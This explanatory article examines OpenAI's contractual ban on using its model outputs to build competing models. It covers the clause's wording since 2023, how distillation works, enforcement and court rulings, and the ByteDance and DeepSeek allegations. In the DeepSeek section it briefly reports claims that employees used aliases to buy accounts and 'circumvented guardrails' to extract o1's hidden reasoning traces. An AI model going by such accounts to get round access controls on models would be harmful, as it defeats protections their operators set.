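# OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to build competing models

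## What the clause forbids and what it allows

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT and sells access to the models behind it. Everyone who uses those models accepts a contract, and OpenAI's main contracts forbid customers to use the models' output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI. The rule dates from March 2023 or earlier, and OpenAI has since invoked it against Chinese companies. Open-source developers have objected to it, and critics have pointed out that OpenAI trained its own models on other people's writing. Some lawyers doubt that a court would enforce it. Because the rule exists only as a contract term, what it forbids depends heavily on the exact wording.

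### Distillation

OpenAI uses *output* to mean what a model returns in response to a user's input. The best-known way to build a model from another model's output is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

A developer who wants a small model that can explain school arithmetic might write 20,000 questions and send them to a large model through its API, the interface that lets programs query it. For a question about when a train arrives if it leaves at 3:40 and travels for 85 minutes, the large model might generate this answer: "85 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes. An hour after 3:40 is 4:40, and 25 minutes after that is 5:05." The developer stores each question with its answer.

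Training then goes word by word. The student receives the question and the start of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the teacher's actual next word a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.2 when *p* is 0.8. The training program adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to shrink the total penalty over all 20,000 answers. By the end the student can usually answer train questions that were not in the set, and it lays out the steps much as the teacher does. The developer did this without access to the teacher's parameters, using only text that anyone with an account can buy, so a company that has paid to build the teacher might want a contract that forbids this.

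### The wording since 2023

OpenAI (2023) told users of both ChatGPT and the API not to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and gave no exceptions. This text dates from 14 March 2023 and is the oldest version seen, but the rule may be older, since the API is.

Five months later, OpenAI introduced a separate contract for businesses. Its *Business terms* (2023), dated 28 August, changed the test from competition with OpenAI to competition with its "products and services", and added two exceptions. The November edition of the *Business terms* (2023) kept the new test and both exceptions. By May 2025 the contract had become the Services Agreement, with the rule in section 3.3(e) and the exceptions moved to the definitions at the end, as "Permitted Exception".

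The current Services Agreement is dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms. The rule seems unchanged since May 2025. OpenAI's version of the agreement for US federal customers is stamped as approved by the General Services Administration on 30 April 2026, and its section 3.3(e) matches the May 2025 text word for word.

The consumer terms have changed even less. OpenAI (2024) had shortened the ban to nine words by December of that year: "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI." OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) contain the same wording, and its *Europe Terms of Use* differ only in the form of the verb. None of these lists an exception. OpenAI also forbids developers of ChatGPT apps from using the requests ChatGPT sends to their apps to develop competing models.

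A change in wording may have narrowed the ban. In March 2023 it covered "output from the Services", with a lowercase *o*, no matter who had asked for it. The business terms from August 2023, and the consumer terms by December 2024, use "Output", a defined term for what comes back from the customer's own input (or, for a business, from its end users' input too). If a stranger posts ChatGPT conversations online and a customer trains a model on them, the customer has a respectable argument under the newer definition that those conversations are not "Output".

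As for the Permitted Exception, it has two parts:

- **Classifiers and embeddings kept in-house.** A customer may use output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided the customer neither distributes them nor makes them commercially available to third parties. A classifier puts an item under one of several labels. Embeddings turn text into lists of numbers, so that a program can find passages with similar meanings.
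- **OpenAI's own models.** A customer may use output to fine-tune, that is to train further, the models that OpenAI offers for that purpose. In 2025 OpenAI widened this from fine-tuning to "fine tune or customize". Distillation is fine here because the student is also an OpenAI product.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, prevail over the main agreement wherever the two conflict. They add no further exception.

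Read literally, the clause bans distillation only when the student model competes with OpenAI. It also covers other ways to "use Output to develop" a competing model, such as having ChatGPT write the training code for a rival chatbot, even if none of its answers go into the training data. Business customers face a separate ban on reverse engineering, which since August 2023 has covered "model extraction or stealing attacks". OpenAI does not explain that phrase, but researchers use it for copying a model's behaviour by querying it, so some distillation might break that rule even if nobody could show that the student model competes with OpenAI. Consumers may not extract output "automatically or programmatically", so a developer with a personal account would break the rule by using a program to put the 20,000 arithmetic questions to ChatGPT.

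### Owning the output

The customer owns the output. OpenAI assigns to the customer all its "right, title, and interest, if any" in output, and the consumer terms contain the same assignment. The customer can print the output, sell it or put it in a film. The clause is compatible with this ownership because it is a promise about conduct. The customer has agreed not to use the output to build competing models.

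In March 2023 OpenAI assigned output to customers only "subject to your compliance with these Terms", so it could have argued that a customer who trained a rival model had never acquired the rights. The later contracts have no such condition. OpenAI now assigns whatever rights it has, and acknowledges with the words "if any" that it may have none, since it is unclear how far copyright protects machine-written text. It can still sue the customer for breach of contract, but it has little basis for a claim against an outsider who later obtains the text.

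OpenAI's service terms do not assign users the rights to the audio ChatGPT produces in voice conversations. Users may not exploit this audio commercially or distribute it as a standalone recording.

### Three cases

OpenAI does not define "compete" in any of these contracts. The business agreement refers to competition with OpenAI's products and services, and that list keeps growing. The service terms of November 2026 cover a version of ChatGPT for hospitals, financial plugins, synthetic voices and a website builder. A start-up training a model for bankers could reasonably have thought in 2023 that it wasn't competing with OpenAI, but it might think differently now.

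**An in-house classifier.** A retailer sends 50,000 old support tickets to an OpenAI model through the API and asks it to label each one "billing", "delivery" or "fault". It trains a small model on those labels and runs it on its own servers to route new tickets. The Permitted Exception covers this model, whether or not it competes with OpenAI, because it classifies data and stays inside the company. Someone who did the same by hand on a personal ChatGPT account would have no exception to rely on. They would have to argue that a ticket sorter does not compete with OpenAI, which is probably right.

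If the retailer licenses the same classifier to other shops, it loses the exception, but that alone doesn't breach the ban. The ban covers only models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, and the exception permits some models that would otherwise be banned. A model outside the exception is therefore a breach only if it competes with OpenAI.

A ticket classifier licensed to other shops may compete with OpenAI, which sells general models that can also sort tickets. Each shop that licenses the classifier has one less reason to pay for those models. But OpenAI's business is general-purpose models, and a program that can only choose among three labels is a poor substitute for one. The exception for in-house classifiers slightly supports OpenAI's side, since it would be unnecessary if classifiers could never compete, though lawyers often write exceptions for things that were never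 forbidden. A cautious seller would get written permission. OpenAI can grant it in the order form, which records a particular customer's purchase and takes precedence over the rest of the agreement.

A company clearly breaches the clause if it collects 100,000 answers from an OpenAI model, trains a general chatbot on them and offers it to the public. The chatbot does the same job as ChatGPT, and because it writes text, it falls outside the exception for models "primarily intended" to classify data. Giving the chatbot away would probably not help, because OpenAI has made no exception for free or non-commercial models, and a free rival can also take customers. The company could lawfully have used the same answers to fine-tune one of OpenAI's own models, because it would have remained OpenAI's customer.

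### What OpenAI can do about a breach

OpenAI's quickest remedy is to limit or suspend access, which the May 2025 agreement allows when a customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, including the usage policies and service terms. OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to give notice first, but may act without notice when reasonably necessary. Ending the contract takes longer because OpenAI must show a material breach, notify the customer in writing and allow thirty days to fix it. If OpenAI then terminates the contract, any minimum spending the customer committed to is due immediately. OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within thirty days of the contract ending, but it may keep inputs and outputs that broke the rules, which would be useful as evidence.

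OpenAI might need that evidence because the agreement gives it no right to inspect a customer's training data or models. It can see the queries and answers but has to infer the rest. Section 3.3 is also missing from the list of provisions that survive the end of the agreement, so a former customer who kept the output and began training on it only after the agreement ended could argue that the promise had lapsed.

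OpenAI must normally seek money through arbitration. After sixty days of trying to settle informally, either side may take the dispute to a single private arbitrator, whose decision is final. OpenAI can instead go to court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, if the aim is to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services" or infringement of intellectual property. An order to stop harvesting answers fits that wording well, but an order to withdraw a finished student model fits less well because the model runs without any further use of OpenAI's services.

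The agreement generally rules out claims for lost profits but makes an exception for breaches of section 3.3, so OpenAI can claim profits it lost to a rival model. However, the agreement also caps total liability, with no exception for breaches of section 3.3. If a customer paid OpenAI $40,000 in the twelve months before the breach and OpenAI proves $3 million in lost profits, OpenAI recovers only $40,000.

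If the arbitrator finds gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the cap does not apply and the customer owes the full $3 million. OpenAI does not define wilful misconduct, but the term probably covers a company that knew the rule and opened accounts under false names to get round it. It probably does not cover the seller of the ticket classifier, who honestly believed that the product did not compete.

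According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, the 2026 agreement still has the twelve-month cap and compulsory arbitration. Federal agencies have better terms. OpenAI may suspend an agency's access only if the law requires it or in a security emergency, and disputes follow the government's own procedure. Individuals are worse off than businesses in one respect, because the cap in OpenAI's consumer terms limits only what OpenAI owes the user, and nothing in those terms limits what the user might owe OpenAI. Consumers outside Europe must also arbitrate unless they opt out within thirty days, while European consumers can use their local courts.

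### Other companies' terms

Other AI companies have similar rules. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six services as they stood on 6 November 2025: ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek. Two annotators read each set of terms, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. Five of the six companies prohibited users from training models on outputs, while DeepSeek allowed this and any other use.

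Pandit and colleagues call the restriction unfair because users carry all the liability for outputs yet cannot use them as they see fit, and because the companies do not distinguish commercial rivals from hobbyists. They also found that every company except Google claimed the right to train on what users type and receive, unless the user opts out. The charge of unfairness is somewhat overstated for OpenAI. The paper's yes-or-no entry for each company hides the difference between a ban on all training and a ban on training competitors, and OpenAI's consumer terms contain the second kind. A hobbyist whose model competes with nobody does not break the clause. But the terms do not define "compete", so hobbyists have to judge for themselves what it means and could lose their accounts if they get it wrong.

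## 2023 and 2024: open models, ByteDance and doubts about enforcement

### Alpaca and Dolly

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University used OpenAI's output to build a working chatbot for less than $600. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from LLaMA 7B, a small language model that Meta had just released to researchers. LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. The team showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model samples from a set of 175 human-written instructions with answers, and had it write more like them. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500 in API fees. Training LLaMA on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

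The five student authors then compared answers from the two models without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89, which surprised the students. The test was small, the students were judging their own model, and Alpaca made plenty of mistakes, such as getting the capital of Tanzania wrong.

Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research because Meta licensed LLaMA for non-commercial use only, OpenAI's terms prohibited developing models that compete with OpenAI, and the team had not built adequate safety measures. They published on 13 March 2023, a day before the date on OpenAI's March 2023 terms, so the rule must be older than that text. Stanford also licensed the dataset for non-commercial use only. OpenAI's terms contain no exception for research, so Stanford seems to have assumed that a model nobody may sell does not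 compete with OpenAI. That reading is reasonable, but OpenAI's contracts do not confirm it.

Databricks, which sells software for building AI systems, trained a model called Dolly on the Stanford dataset and released it the same month. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that users mostly wanted to know whether they could use Dolly commercially. He had to tell them no because of OpenAI's terms.

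Databricks then ran a contest in which its employees wrote new training data and improved each other's examples, as Tech Brew described in *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). They answered open questions, summarised texts and wrote creative prose, producing 15,000 prompts with responses. Ghodsi put the cost at millions of dollars, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. Even at $2 million, each example would have cost about $130, while Stanford had paid OpenAI less than a cent per example.

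Databricks used this data to train Dolly 2.0, which it released in April 2023. It built the model on Pythia, from the open-source group EleutherAI, so it also avoided Meta's licence. It published the data under a Creative Commons licence, as Willison noted in *Free Dolly*, and businesses were free to use both the model and the data. Ghodsi hoped that companies would use Databricks' software to build on the data.

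### The objections of open-source developers

Ghodsi complained of "industrial capture", as VentureBeat reported in *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use*. Anyone could download models such as Alpaca, but no business could safely build on them, and Ghodsi said the whole community had been "tiptoeing around" the problem. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, later made the objection in legal terms in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They class the clause with non-compete agreements because it bars customers who buy text from OpenAI from using it to enter OpenAI's market. They also think such restrictive terms discourage good-faith research.

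The evidence on whether the clause held back research is mixed. It certainly cost Databricks money, and it probably deterred other companies with cautious lawyers. But developers kept publishing datasets made with OpenAI's models, and some did so openly, including a project that called itself GPT4All.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how many datasets this affected. It traced the origins and licences of 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections, and marked the collections that contain text from OpenAI's models. At least five do: Alpaca, GPT-4-Alpaca, GPT4All-J, ShareGPT and OpenOrca. Together they hold about 5.2 million exchanges, about four-fifths of them in OpenOrca. The true total is probably higher, since these are only the collections whose names or descriptions make the source obvious.

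The label on such a dataset may not include any of this information. Mahari and colleagues found that more than 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main sites for sharing code and models, were listed as "unspecified". Of the licences that Hugging Face did show, they found that 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the author had intended, often a more permissive one. They also point to WizardCoder, a programming model whose developers licensed it for commercial use despite training it on OpenAI's output.

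Eric Hartford, who makes the open models Dolphin and Samantha, thinks that people who download these datasets have little to worry about. He argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that the clause binds the user who generated the text, not the text itself. OpenAI gives that user ownership of the output, so the user can publish it under a permissive licence. Anyone else can then train a competing model on it, because they have not agreed to OpenAI's terms.

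As a matter of contract law this is largely right, but Hartford does not mention that many people who download a dataset have OpenAI accounts of their own and so have accepted the same terms. Under the broad wording of March 2023, OpenAI could have claimed they were in breach. Hartford was writing after the October 2024 update, and the argument is much stronger under the narrower definition of "Output" that probably applied by then.

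### ByteDance

Stanford and Databricks had made a special effort to comply with the clause. In December 2023, the technology news site The Verge reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, had been secretly breaking it.

The reporter, Alex Heath, had obtained internal ByteDance documents about Project Seed, the company's effort to build a large language model. The Decoder summarised his report in *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft*. ByteDance wanted to match GPT-3.5 by the end of 2023 and GPT-4 by the middle of 2024. According to the documents, it had used OpenAI's API at nearly every stage of development, including training and evaluation. Employees had discussed how to "whitewash" the evidence through "data desensitization" on the company's messaging platform. They often used up all the API access ByteDance had bought, AI Business reported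 in *TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI's API to Build Rival Models*. Most of this access came from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service under similar rules.

OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, said that ByteDance's use of the API had been "minimal" and that OpenAI was investigating. If ByteDance was found to have broken the rules, it would have to make changes or lose the account.

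Felix's description of ByteDance's use as "minimal" is hard to reconcile with employees using up their full allowance. Felix may have meant only the use through ByteDance's account with OpenAI, while the heavy use was through Azure. If so, the suspension may have had little effect on Project Seed, because OpenAI had cut off only the less used of two ways to access the same models.

ByteDance admitted part of the story through its spokesperson Jodi Seth, who told The Verge that engineers had used GPT-generated data to annotate the model early in Project Seed, and that the company had removed this data from its training set around the middle of 2023. ByteDance also said that Microsoft had licensed it to use GPT, and that it used GPT in products outside China. It ran Doubao, its Chinese chatbot, on its own model.

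ByteDance told AI Business that a small group of engineers had used the API for an experimental model that was never launched. The company said it had stopped this in April 2023 and told staff not to add GPT-generated text to the training data of its own models. It said it had then compared samples of its labelled data with OpenAI's output to check whether labellers were pasting in ChatGPT's answers. On 18 December, Caixin Global (2023) also reported in *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* that ByteDance dated its safeguards to April.

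The two dates are compatible, since ByteDance could have stopped adding the data in April and removed the old data a few months later. But if ByteDance's account is true, the documents must either cover only the early months or be exaggerated, and outsiders cannot check which. Even by its own account, ByteDance may have broken the clause twice. Using GPT to annotate training data for a future ChatGPT rival clearly counts as using output to develop a competing model. ByteDance also said that its engineers still used GPT "to a very limited extent" for evaluation, such as scoring benchmarks. Developers test a model to decide what to change, so this could also count as using output to develop it.

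OpenAI does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) still cited The Verge for the claim that ByteDance had used ChatGPT technology in Doubao.

### Why a court might refuse to enforce the clause

OpenAI could suspend ByteDance without going to court. Damages or an injunction would be harder to get. Henderson and Lemley noted in December 2024 that no AI company had yet tried to enforce its terms by seeking either, and they think a company that tried would probably have trouble.

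Their argument begins with copyright. A software company can sue people who copy its program outside the terms of the licence, because it owns the copyright. OpenAI probably has no copyright in its models' output. The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author, and its guidance of March 2023 gave the example of a user asking a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The Office would not register the poem, because the model determines the rhymes and the words of each line. It compared the prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. If anyone has rights in such a text, it is more likely to be the user, and OpenAI has assigned any rights it had to the customer.

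OpenAI would therefore have to sue for breach of contract, which is a state-law claim. The customer could reply with preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that cover the same ground. If Congress has left something free to copy, a company should not be able to get the equivalent of a copyright in it by posting terms on a website. Most courts ask whether the claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement, but they disagree about whether a broken promise is enough.

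The federal appeals court in Chicago decided in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) that copyright law usually does not prevent a company from enforcing contract terms that restrict copying or use. It enforced a licence that came in the box with a database and prohibited commercial use, even though the buyer had never signed anything. Many courts have followed that decision. In 2022 the appeals court in New York took a stricter view in a case about Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court rejected the claim because the company was trying to control copying, which copyright law already governs. Henderson and Lemley consider an AI company whose output a rival has used for training to be in almost exactly the same position as Genius.

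Genius's situation differs from OpenAI's in two ways. Google was accused of taking text from Genius's public website, whereas a company that distils an OpenAI model has normally opened an account, accepted the terms and paid. Genius also wanted to stop the copying itself, while OpenAI lets customers copy, sell and publish output freely but forbids using it to build competing models.

Henderson and Lemley get more support from *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, which William Alsup, a federal judge in California, decided in May 2024. Bright Data had collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them. X did not own the posts, so it sued over its terms of use. Alsup found that enforcing those terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. He reasoned that X had no right to exclude others from the posts, that its terms would have left no room for fair use (the defence that allows some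 copying without permission), and that X would have taken private control of material Congress had left open to everyone. Henderson and Lemley think that a ban on training competing models fails on all three grounds.

But Alsup expressly set aside the case of "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". His concern was the standard terms that X had imposed on hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's consumer terms are similar, but a business agreement with a negotiated order form is not. Other judges are also free to disagree with his decision, and Law360's *Data Scraper Prevails In Spat With X Corp., Judge Finds Copyright Preemption* (2024) notes that X was allowed to amend its complaint. The legal scholar Guy Rub welcomed the ruling on Eric Goldman's blog, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, but acknowledged that Alsup's approach avoided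 a long line of decisions in which the appeals court for the western states had refused to let copyright law override contract claims. Those decisions matter to OpenAI because it is based in San Francisco.

Alsup's second reason for rejecting the contract claim was that X had not shown that the scraping harmed it. Under California law, a company cannot sue over a breach that caused no damage, MediaPost reported in *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*. OpenAI would also have to show a loss. It could point to customers who left for the rival model, but it might struggle to prove that they left because of the distillation.

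Henderson and Lemley agree with Hartford that the terms bind only the people who accepted them. Suppose a student puts 100,000 questions to ChatGPT and posts the answers, and a start-up that has no OpenAI account trains a chatbot on them. OpenAI has no contract with the start-up. It might accuse the student of helping the start-up evade the rule, but AI companies generally let users share output, and the student could not pay much in damages. A company can also collect data itself without being bound. In January 2024 a California court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data because that company could gather public information from Facebook and Instagram without logging in.

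Under competition law, a company may generally choose its customers, but courts are more suspicious when it sells only to people who agree not to compete with it. Henderson and Lemley cite a suit against LinkedIn, which had allegedly given better access to its data to companies that signed non-compete agreements. A judge allowed that suit to proceed in March 2024. Henderson and Lemley also mention copyright misuse, a doctrine that stops owners from using a copyright to control things it does not cover. An appeals court applied it in 1990 to a software licence that kept customers out of the market for 99 years. But the doctrine is a defence to copyright claims, and OpenAI would be suing for breach of contract.

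This seems to be a weaker part of their case, because the clause only bars competitors from using OpenAI's outputs. They can still build a rival model from anything else, as Databricks did. But the harm to competition would be larger if every leading AI company had such a clause and no one could build a good model without synthetic data.

OpenAI's other legal options look worse. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the federal anti-hacking law has not covered people who had permission to use a system but broke the owner's rules. To sue in California for trespass on its servers, OpenAI would have to show that they were damaged.

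### OpenAI's best case and the later rulings

OpenAI would have its best chance against a business that signed the agreement, paid for the API and trained a competing chatbot on the answers. The business could hardly deny that it had made a contract. If the judge followed *ProCD*, its promise would be enough to defeat preemption, and OpenAI could then try to prove lost profits. Henderson and Lemley concede that courts might well enforce some terms against a user who actually agreed to them, but they rate the ban on competing models as the term least likely to survive.

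A more recent ruling from Alsup's court favours OpenAI's side of the argument. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic had the case moved to federal court by arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). Thompson found that Reddit's ban on scraping for commercial use imposed duties that go beyond copyright, so federal law did not override the contract claim.

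OpenAI could make the same argument about its clause, since a duty not to build a competing model also goes beyond anything in copyright law. However, Thompson was deciding which court should hear the case, and Reddit has not yet shown that Anthropic broke any contract. A judge might also see OpenAI's clause differently because it restricts what customers do with text OpenAI has sold them, while the ruling concerned a ban on taking data from a site.

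AI companies may hesitate to bring such a case, as Anthropic's position shows. Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models, and a win on preemption would have made that ban harder to enforce. Henderson and Lemley had suggested that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably gain more than they lost if copyright law overrode most restrictions on scraping, because they collect so much data themselves.

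A dispute between two legal technology companies, Fastcase and Alexi, is closer to the facts OpenAI would rely on. Fastcase licensed its data to Alexi and later sued for breach of contract, among other claims, alleging that Alexi had used the data for a generative AI product. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes the early stages. Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to rule out such a use. In December 2025 the case was still pending, and Alexi was asking the court to restore the relationship while it continued. If OpenAI sued a business customer, the two sides would probably argue similarly over what "compete" covers.

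In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Thomson Reuters did win against a competitor, Ross, that had trained a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. In February 2025 a federal court held that the copying was not fair use and rejected Ross's defence of copyright misuse, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*.

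The case weakens one of Henderson and Lemley's points. They assume that fair use should protect training a new model on an older one's output, but Ross lost while building a direct competitor to the service it had copied. However, Thomson Reuters won because it owned a copyright in summaries that people had written. OpenAI could not bring a copyright claim over its models' output, so it would still depend on its contract. Any claim for damages under that contract would normally go to a private arbitrator, whose decision would not bind a court in the next case.

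## 2025: the DeepSeek accusation and the charge of hypocrisy

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in a written reasoning trace before answering. R1 is also open-weight, which means anyone can download its trained parameters. OpenAI had previewed its own reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier. R1 was cheaper, and US share prices plunged. OpenAI soon suggested that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

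### What OpenAI alleged

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025). In a more careful statement quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), OpenAI said only that it was "aware of and reviewing" indications of distillation. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating a group linked to DeepSeek. Its sources thought the group might have broken OpenAI's terms or got round the limits on how much data it could obtain, as quoted in 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole*.

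David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sacks was referring to evidence held by OpenAI, so his statement is probably not independent support for the accusation. Sacks gave no details of the evidence, and OpenAI declined to give Nolan any.

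OpenAI said that it had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts at distillation and had revoked the accounts involved. But it did not tell Nolan whose accounts they were, or whether any text from them had gone into R1. So in January 2025, the public had OpenAI's word that someone had been distilling its models, and knew that it suspected DeepSeek.

### The House committee's report

The accusation became more specific in April 2025, when the House of Representatives' select committee on China published a report on DeepSeek. CyberScoop reported that US companies had told the committee that DeepSeek employees used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts. OpenAI wrote to the committee that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails" to extract reasoning from its models. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning trace from users, so training on it would have required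 getting around that protection.

OpenAI also said in its letter that R1's reasoning contained structures and phrases like those of OpenAI's models. It said that DeepSeek employees had used its models to grade other models' answers and to filter and transform training data. Using the models this way, like ByteDance's use of GPT to annotate data, could break the clause even if DeepSeek never trained R1 on text OpenAI's models wrote.

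The committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. It based this finding on meetings with US companies and on letters like OpenAI's, and published no account records, queries or payments. It also seems to have quoted an outdated version of the clause, because it cited OpenAI's terms of December 2024 but printed the older ban on using "output from the Services". The error makes little difference if DeepSeek employees held accounts, since both versions would bind them.

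A year later Mahmood (2026) testified to the same committee on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that independent reporting had corroborated the finding. Reporters can find out who bought accounts, but they would need DeepSeek's training files, or someone who had seen them, to know what went into R1. OpenAI and other US companies made further accusations in 2026.

### DeepSeek's reply

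DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The best support for this denial is the training method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe an earlier model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error. They began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model that had only learned to continue text, and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. Leaving aside a smaller matter of formatting, a correct attempt earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The training program then scored each attempt against the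 others:

*A* = (*r* − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the correct attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. At this stage the model learns from its own attempts, without a teacher's reasoning.

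R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggest DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's examples, though he could not be completely sure that it hadn't used them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

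R1-Zero is not the model that caused the stir, though. It mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 in several more stages. A longer version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the data for these stages in its appendices:

- **A few thousand starting examples.** DeepSeek took reasoning traces from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, DeepSeek used its own V3 model (V3 Base after fine-tuning) to refine the text, and people checked the results.
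- **About 600,000 reasoning examples.** An intermediate version of R1 wrote these, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Where a program could not check an answer, V3 was the judge.
- **About 200,000 other examples**, such as writing and translation. DeepSeek reused part of the data on which it had fine-tuned V3.

This is a fairly full answer to the charge that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning, but it is less complete on the rest. V3 refined the starting examples, and its training data supplied part of the last group, so the question remains how DeepSeek built V3. The appendices also name V3 as the judge of answers, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim about grading, but DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's models for grading at another point.

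The referees also could not check the list against the data, which DeepSeek has not published with the paper. The main text of the Nature paper describes the training data in a single sentence, according to *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic's account of reading the paper.

### OpenAI's text on ordinary web pages

*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that R1's base model, V3 Base, may have picked up knowledge "indirectly" from OpenAI's models. V3 Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books, and the paper notes that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally add OpenAI's text during the "cooldown", the last part of this early training.

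If DeepSeek only collected public web pages, OpenAI has a weak case, because collecting them does not require accepting OpenAI's terms.

It also means that R1's behaviour can't settle the dispute. Suppose a program trained to recognise the style of OpenAI's models attributes 70% of DeepSeek's answers to OpenAI. Suppose too that a score this high would occur 90% of the time if DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models on purpose, and 60% of the time if it had only trained on a web full of ChatGPT's answers. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the probability of deliberate distillation at only 60%, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. The test might be excellent at recognising OpenAI's style and still provide little evidence of how DeepSeek's model acquired it.

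Another weakness of such a program is that, if it must choose from a fixed list of models, it will attribute an unlisted model's answers to the most similar model on the list. Even a chatbot that introduces itself as ChatGPT may have learned to do so from web pages, where such introductions are common.

A match with o1's hidden reasoning traces would be better evidence, because few of those were on the web for DeepSeek to collect. This may be what OpenAI meant by similar "reasoning structures". But outsiders can't repeat the comparison, because OpenAI kept the traces hidden. Two models might also develop the same habits if they are rewarded for the same thing. R1-Zero began writing "wait" and rechecking its steps partway through training, while learning only from its own attempts.

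The evidence that could settle the matter is private. OpenAI has the account records, and DeepSeek has the training data. Someone would need to find the same text in both, then show that DeepSeek got it from the accounts and not from a web page. Even then, OpenAI could not remove R1 from circulation, because people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face by September 2025.

### The charge of hypocrisy

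404 Media responded to OpenAI's complaint with more than a line of "hahaha". It called the complaint "incredibly ironic" because OpenAI had itself gathered data from "all of humankind", mostly without authorisation and sometimes in violation of its sources' terms of service.

The charge of hypocrisy combines two complaints, which need different answers. The copyright complaint is that OpenAI copied books, articles and other protected works without asking. The contract complaint is that it broke other companies' terms and now expects customers to keep to its own.

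The best-known accusation that OpenAI itself broke a contract involves YouTube. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos with Whisper, its speech recognition tool, and used the text to train GPT-4. It also reported that some employees had discussed whether this might break YouTube's rules, which restrict automated collection.

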